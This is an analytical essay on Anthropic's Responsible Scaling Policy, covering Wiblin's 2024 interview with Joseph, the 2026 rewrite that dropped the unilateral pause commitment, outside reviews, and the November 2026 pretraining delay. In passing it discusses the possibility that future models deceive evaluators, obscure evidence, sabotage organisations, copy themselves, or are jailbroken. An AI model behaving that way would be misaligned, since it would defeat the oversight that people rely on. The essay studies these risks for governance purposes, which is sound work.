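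It is less convincing as a reply to Wiblin, who mostly wanted Anthropic to say what risk it believed it was running. He imagined the company privately putting the chance of theft at 1% to 3% a year and going ahead, while governments took "extremely unlikely" to mean there was no danger. He conceded that a company acting in bad faith could always claim to be below its limit. Joseph said that staff should estimate an acceptable level of danger and discuss it with close colleagues in these terms. If rough numbers help staff decide whether to take a risk, they should also help everyone else exposed to it, as long as Anthropic says how rough they are.

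### Neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous

Joseph expected the evidence to become much less ambiguous as models improved. He said that if Anthropic built something really dangerous, it could make "a very clear case" that it was dangerous. He thought most people opposed a pause in 2024 because they didn't yet believe in the risk, and that no company or government would want to be responsible for a disaster. Wiblin thought he might be right, and mentioned the commentator Stefan Schubert's term "sleepwalk bias", the mistake of imagining that people will do nothing about a problem even once it is obvious.

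The danger was not obvious in the first real case. After the October 2024 revision, Anthropic no longer relied on tests fixed in advance and instead had to show that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. In May 2025 it could no longer show this for Claude Opus 4, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. Nine months later, Karnofsky acknowledged that the company couldn't show that the risk was high either, despite significant effort that included a well-funded randomised controlled trial whose results it had not yet published. Joseph's three possible outcomes had not included a model whose danger was still uncertain after most of a year.

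Anthropic deserves some credit for resolving the doubt in favour of caution. But it had the ASL-3 safeguards ready and could go on selling the model once they were running. If the required safeguards had not existed, the same doubt could have meant a long pause. Williams and Freund report that one reason Anthropic gave for rewriting the policy in 2026 was that the old version had created an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold. When the evidence is this ambiguous, the result can easily depend on who judges it.

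### Outside reviewers

Wiblin compared the RSP to company accounts, which the law requires outside auditors to check. Joseph said he too would feel more comfortable if an external group judged the results. He thought this wasn't practical yet, because accounting is an established profession with clear rules, while no auditor existed whom everyone trusted to certify that a model couldn't copy itself across the internet. Wiblin hoped that policies like the RSP would show there was a market for such auditors, and Joseph liked the idea.

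In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, an outside nonprofit, worked with Anthropic to test the autonomous abilities of a model similar to Claude 2. The first RSP also said outside audits should support the safety measures at ASL-4, but this was part of an early sketch of that level, not a firm commitment.

Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions properly. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research.

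The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its board members, can also demand a review, and the reviewers need its approval. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. Anthropic can withhold parts of the report from them only where the law requires it or to protect its own legal rights, and it asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its judgements about risk were right.

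Williams and Freund complained that the conditions for a compulsory review were narrow and that Anthropic would meanwhile be "grading its own homework". They wrote before April 2026, when Anthropic gave the trust the power to ask for a review, so part of their complaint is out of date. Anthropic still says that no well-established organisations do this kind of work, which is more or less what Joseph said in 2024. Williams and Freund replied that the company could help create them by committing to work with them.

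Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that an outside review of Anthropic's first risk report was already under way, although the policy didn't require one. He thought that committing to compulsory reviews later would push Anthropic to practise now and would show potential reviewers that there would be demand. He admitted that the trigger for compulsory reviews should ideally have come somewhat earlier, and that it was set so late partly because his team had spent its limited time on other things.

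The lateness matters because, as Anthropic warns in its policy, models at that level might do much of the research behind the risk assessments and might also be good at deception and at obscuring evidence. A reviewer who comes in at that point can criticise the reasoning in a report and ask follow-up questions. The reviewer would find it much harder to tell from a report whether the testers had missed something the model could do, which was the failure Joseph feared most.

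## Would Anthropic keep a policy that it could rewrite?

Before the interview, Wiblin asked people on Twitter what worried them most about the RSP. The most common answer was that the policy isn't legally binding, so Anthropic could drop it when things really mattered. Wiblin told Joseph he had a more general version of this worry, that it is very hard to commit a company in advance to something most of its people don't want to do.

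Wiblin's example was OpenAI, which had long said that its nonprofit board would keep it focused on safety. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. He took no view on whether the board had been right. Staff, and perhaps investors and the public, had in effect overruled it, and Wiblin concluded that power in a company doesn't always follow the organisational chart.

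Joseph told 80,000 Hours that the RSP would be hard to abandon because the board had passed it as formal policy. Anyone who wanted to ignore it would have to persuade the board, the company's leaders and the employees. He said that if someone told him to train a model regardless, he would answer, "No, we said we would do that", and that if he gave in, his team would refuse. He couldn't picture anyone proposing to skip the RSP for one model because there was a lot of money to be made.

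Wiblin thought the Long-Term Benefit Trust decided what was in the policy. Joseph explained that the board decides, and that the trust would eventually elect most of the board's members. He believed both bodies had real authority, but agreed with Wiblin that formal powers weren't enough without a staff who cared.

Relying on staff is odd after OpenAI's staff helped to reverse their board's decision. Anthropic's employees may well care more about safety, and Joseph was probably sincere about what he would refuse to do. But he was imagining somebody breaking a policy that was still in force. If the board changes the policy first, an employee who asks whether a new model complies will be told that it does, and will have no violation to refuse to take part in. Joseph did mention that Anthropic could amend the RSP, but he was thinking of replacing a test that had turned out to be too easy.

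Joseph also said that if Anthropic changed the RSP in a way that "everyone thought was silly and really added risks", then "people should lose trust".

### The escape clause and the state hackers

Wiblin had noticed an apparent escape clause that, as he read it, let Anthropic do something it thought dangerous if a competitor with no serious policy was getting too far ahead. He worried that this would undo the whole policy, because anyone who didn't expect Anthropic to lead, or most of its rivals to be careful, should expect the company to use the clause.

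Joseph called the exception a last resort, not a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for a company that was falling behind commercially. He said nobody knew what the last stage of a race to AGI would look like, and the stakes might be so high that going ahead was the best choice. The 2023 policy limited the exception to extreme emergencies, which is closer to Joseph's account than to Wiblin's. But a company that is losing a race it considers vital can easily believe it is in an emergency, and Anthropic would decide whether it was in one.

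In Wiblin's other scenario, Anthropic could weaken its policy without acting in bad faith. Anthropic had suggested that ASL-4 and ASL-5 would require it to protect its models' weights from the most persistent state-backed hackers. It had also acknowledged that nobody knew how to do this against a state willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more, especially if the weights had to be on internet-connected computers so that customers could use the model. Wiblin thought no company could solve this alone, so without government help Anthropic would eventually have to choose between a lengthy pause and a weaker policy. He expected strong pressure to weaken it.

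Joseph answered that Anthropic should pause and put all its effort into safety and security, perhaps with outside experts. If that failed, it should warn governments and other companies that the danger was imminent. He said that people don't have to follow incentives, and pointed out that Wiblin could probably have made more money doing something other than podcasting.

Wiblin asked whether Anthropic would have to take the risk or become irrelevant if months or years went by while other companies were less careful and the government did nothing. Joseph replied that the RSP would never demand zero risk, and that the company might accept extreme restrictions, such as letting only one person have access to a model. Beyond that, he treated becoming irrelevant as one more way a business can fail, like being unable to build better models. His answer implied that Anthropic should keep its policy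 even if doing so ruined the company.

### Small revisions

When Anthropic first revised the policy, in October 2024, it also listed where it had fallen short of the old one. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that none of this had added much risk. The missing techniques are still a little embarrassing, because Joseph had named under-elicitation as his biggest worry a few months earlier.

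The next revision, on 31 March 2025, removed the promise to define ASL-4 before Anthropic had a model at ASL-3. Anthropic explained in the changelog that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

It is debatable whether Anthropic broke its word here. In the same revision, it did part of the promised work. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, and it split the threshold for AI research into two levels, with more detail on the safeguards for each. But Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 less than two months later, so it dropped the promise just as it was about to matter. The reason it gave is sensible enough, but the timing suited the company so well that an outsider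 can't tell whether it simplified the policy for that reason or for its own convenience.

Anthropic then narrowed ASL-3 security on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the safeguards. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main danger from weapons knowledge was many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than theft.

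### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy from scratch. The old version barred Anthropic from training or releasing a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

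| What a model could do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends that every frontier developer do |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons of known kinds | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing it makes individuals or small teams much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
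| Help expert-backed teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Apply ASL-3-strength protections to more uses of the model, and give policymakers advice on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against states |
| Sabotage the work of organisations that rely on it heavily | Report on its abilities, its behaviour and how staff monitor it | Make a strong argument that it won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
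| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, check models for bad goals, and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that no user, state or insider (including the chief executive) could use it to cause a catastrophe, and that it won't cause one by itself |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known kinds of weapons and on sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it. The gap between what it recommends and what it promises is widest for models that automate AI research. It promises a good deal of work on the risks from these models, but doesn't promise that the work will be enough before it trains or releases one.

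The company also has to publish a roadmap of safety goals. These are not binding, but Anthropic says it will grade its progress in public and try not to lower goals simply because it can't reach them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, staff met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. They built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the combined efforts of the people who look for them in the company's bug bounty programme. This is evidence that a goal can lead to work without being binding. However, Anthropic had chosen this goal because it was achievable, and it graded its own progress.

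The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve it. Anthropic must then publish how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to warn the public.

Anthropic retained a promise to delay in two situations. Both involve highly capable models, roughly those that could double the speed of AI progress. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards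 are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers the situation Wiblin described, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that situation Anthropic may carry on. The 2023 policy required it to stop except in an emergency, so what Joseph called a last resort is now more or less the normal rule.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect. None of the changes it described for the first three of these revisions restored the old commitment, although in April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

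### A changed policy or a broken promise?

Anthropic's official reasons, given on the day of the rewrite, were that ambiguous test results had weakened its case for asking others to act, that the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that one company might find the later safeguards impossible to build. RAND, a research institute, says its highest security standard, meant to stop top-priority attacks by the most capable institutions, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

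Wiblin had said much the same about security in 2024. Anthropic had also known about the difficulty, but it had hoped that by the time its models became that dangerous, the world would see the risk and governments would help. It gave up the commitment before it reached the higher levels, so Wiblin was right about which way Anthropic would move and, if anything, expected it to hold out longer than it did.

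This reasoning rests on Anthropic's claim that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky made a similar case in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). His other reasons for the change included the ambiguous evidence of danger and the old policy's unreachable security targets.

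Karnofsky also answered the charge that Anthropic had broken a promise. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the RSP and had always warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that Anthropic's employees had presented the policy as binding. A fair amount of evidence supports him. In 2023 the company described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Williams and Freund, who had no reason to favour either side, also describe the first RSP as a commitment to pause if safeguards weren't ready. In his interview, Joseph mentioned the process for amending the policy and defended the escape clause, but he also said that he and his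 team would refuse to ignore the RSP, and listeners could reasonably have concluded that it was a firm promise.

Anthropic didn't break its rules by changing them. The rules allowed the board to approve a new version, and the company published that version with its reasons. This is better than quietly ignoring the old version or changing it in the middle of a crisis. But people value a promise to pause because it settles in advance what a company will do when pausing is expensive. If the company can withdraw the promise once pausing looks expensive, the promise doesn't settle this, even if the company follows the correct procedure. People who took a job at Anthropic, or trusted it more than its rivals, because of the pause commitment have a legitimate complaint even if the policy's terms allowed the change.

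Joseph's test doesn't settle the matter, because people disagree about whether the change added risk. If Anthropic would have paused, removing the commitment increased the risk, unless Anthropic is right that pausing alone does more harm than good. If it would never have paused, the change added little risk, but the earlier promise was misleading.

The claim that a company has to stay at the front is also open to doubt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, conceded that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the safety standard Anthropic sets for others is still "woefully inadequate", so it is not worth speeding up the race to set it, especially when Anthropic could do so from second place. His point seems right for a company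 a few months behind. It is weaker for one that has paused for years, which would probably have little left to show its rivals.

### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after giving up the commitment to pause, Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage Joseph was in charge of in 2024, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused general releases of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

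The policy doesn't seem to have required either step. Amodei described what the company had done as voluntary and unilateral. He also wrote that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it unlikely that Anthropic had the clear lead that would oblige it to wait. He didn't suggest that it was catching up with safer competitors, either. He still rejected a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

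The delay seems to have been more than a gesture. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company might extend it, and that it was moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from its model-building teams to work such as alignment and security. It had already moved dozens. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, so investors didn't punish it for waiting six weeks, though they might feel differently about the open-ended pause that Joseph and Wiblin had discussed.

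When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a trick like that. In September, after earlier temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The November delay was ad hoc in this sense, because Anthropic chose when to begin it and can choose when to end it.

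The pretraining delay may not have slowed progress much either. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that it would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought this was probably a slight underestimate. The estimate is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The group expected a larger effect from another step Amodei announced, an experimental rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. The group's median estimate was that this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress.
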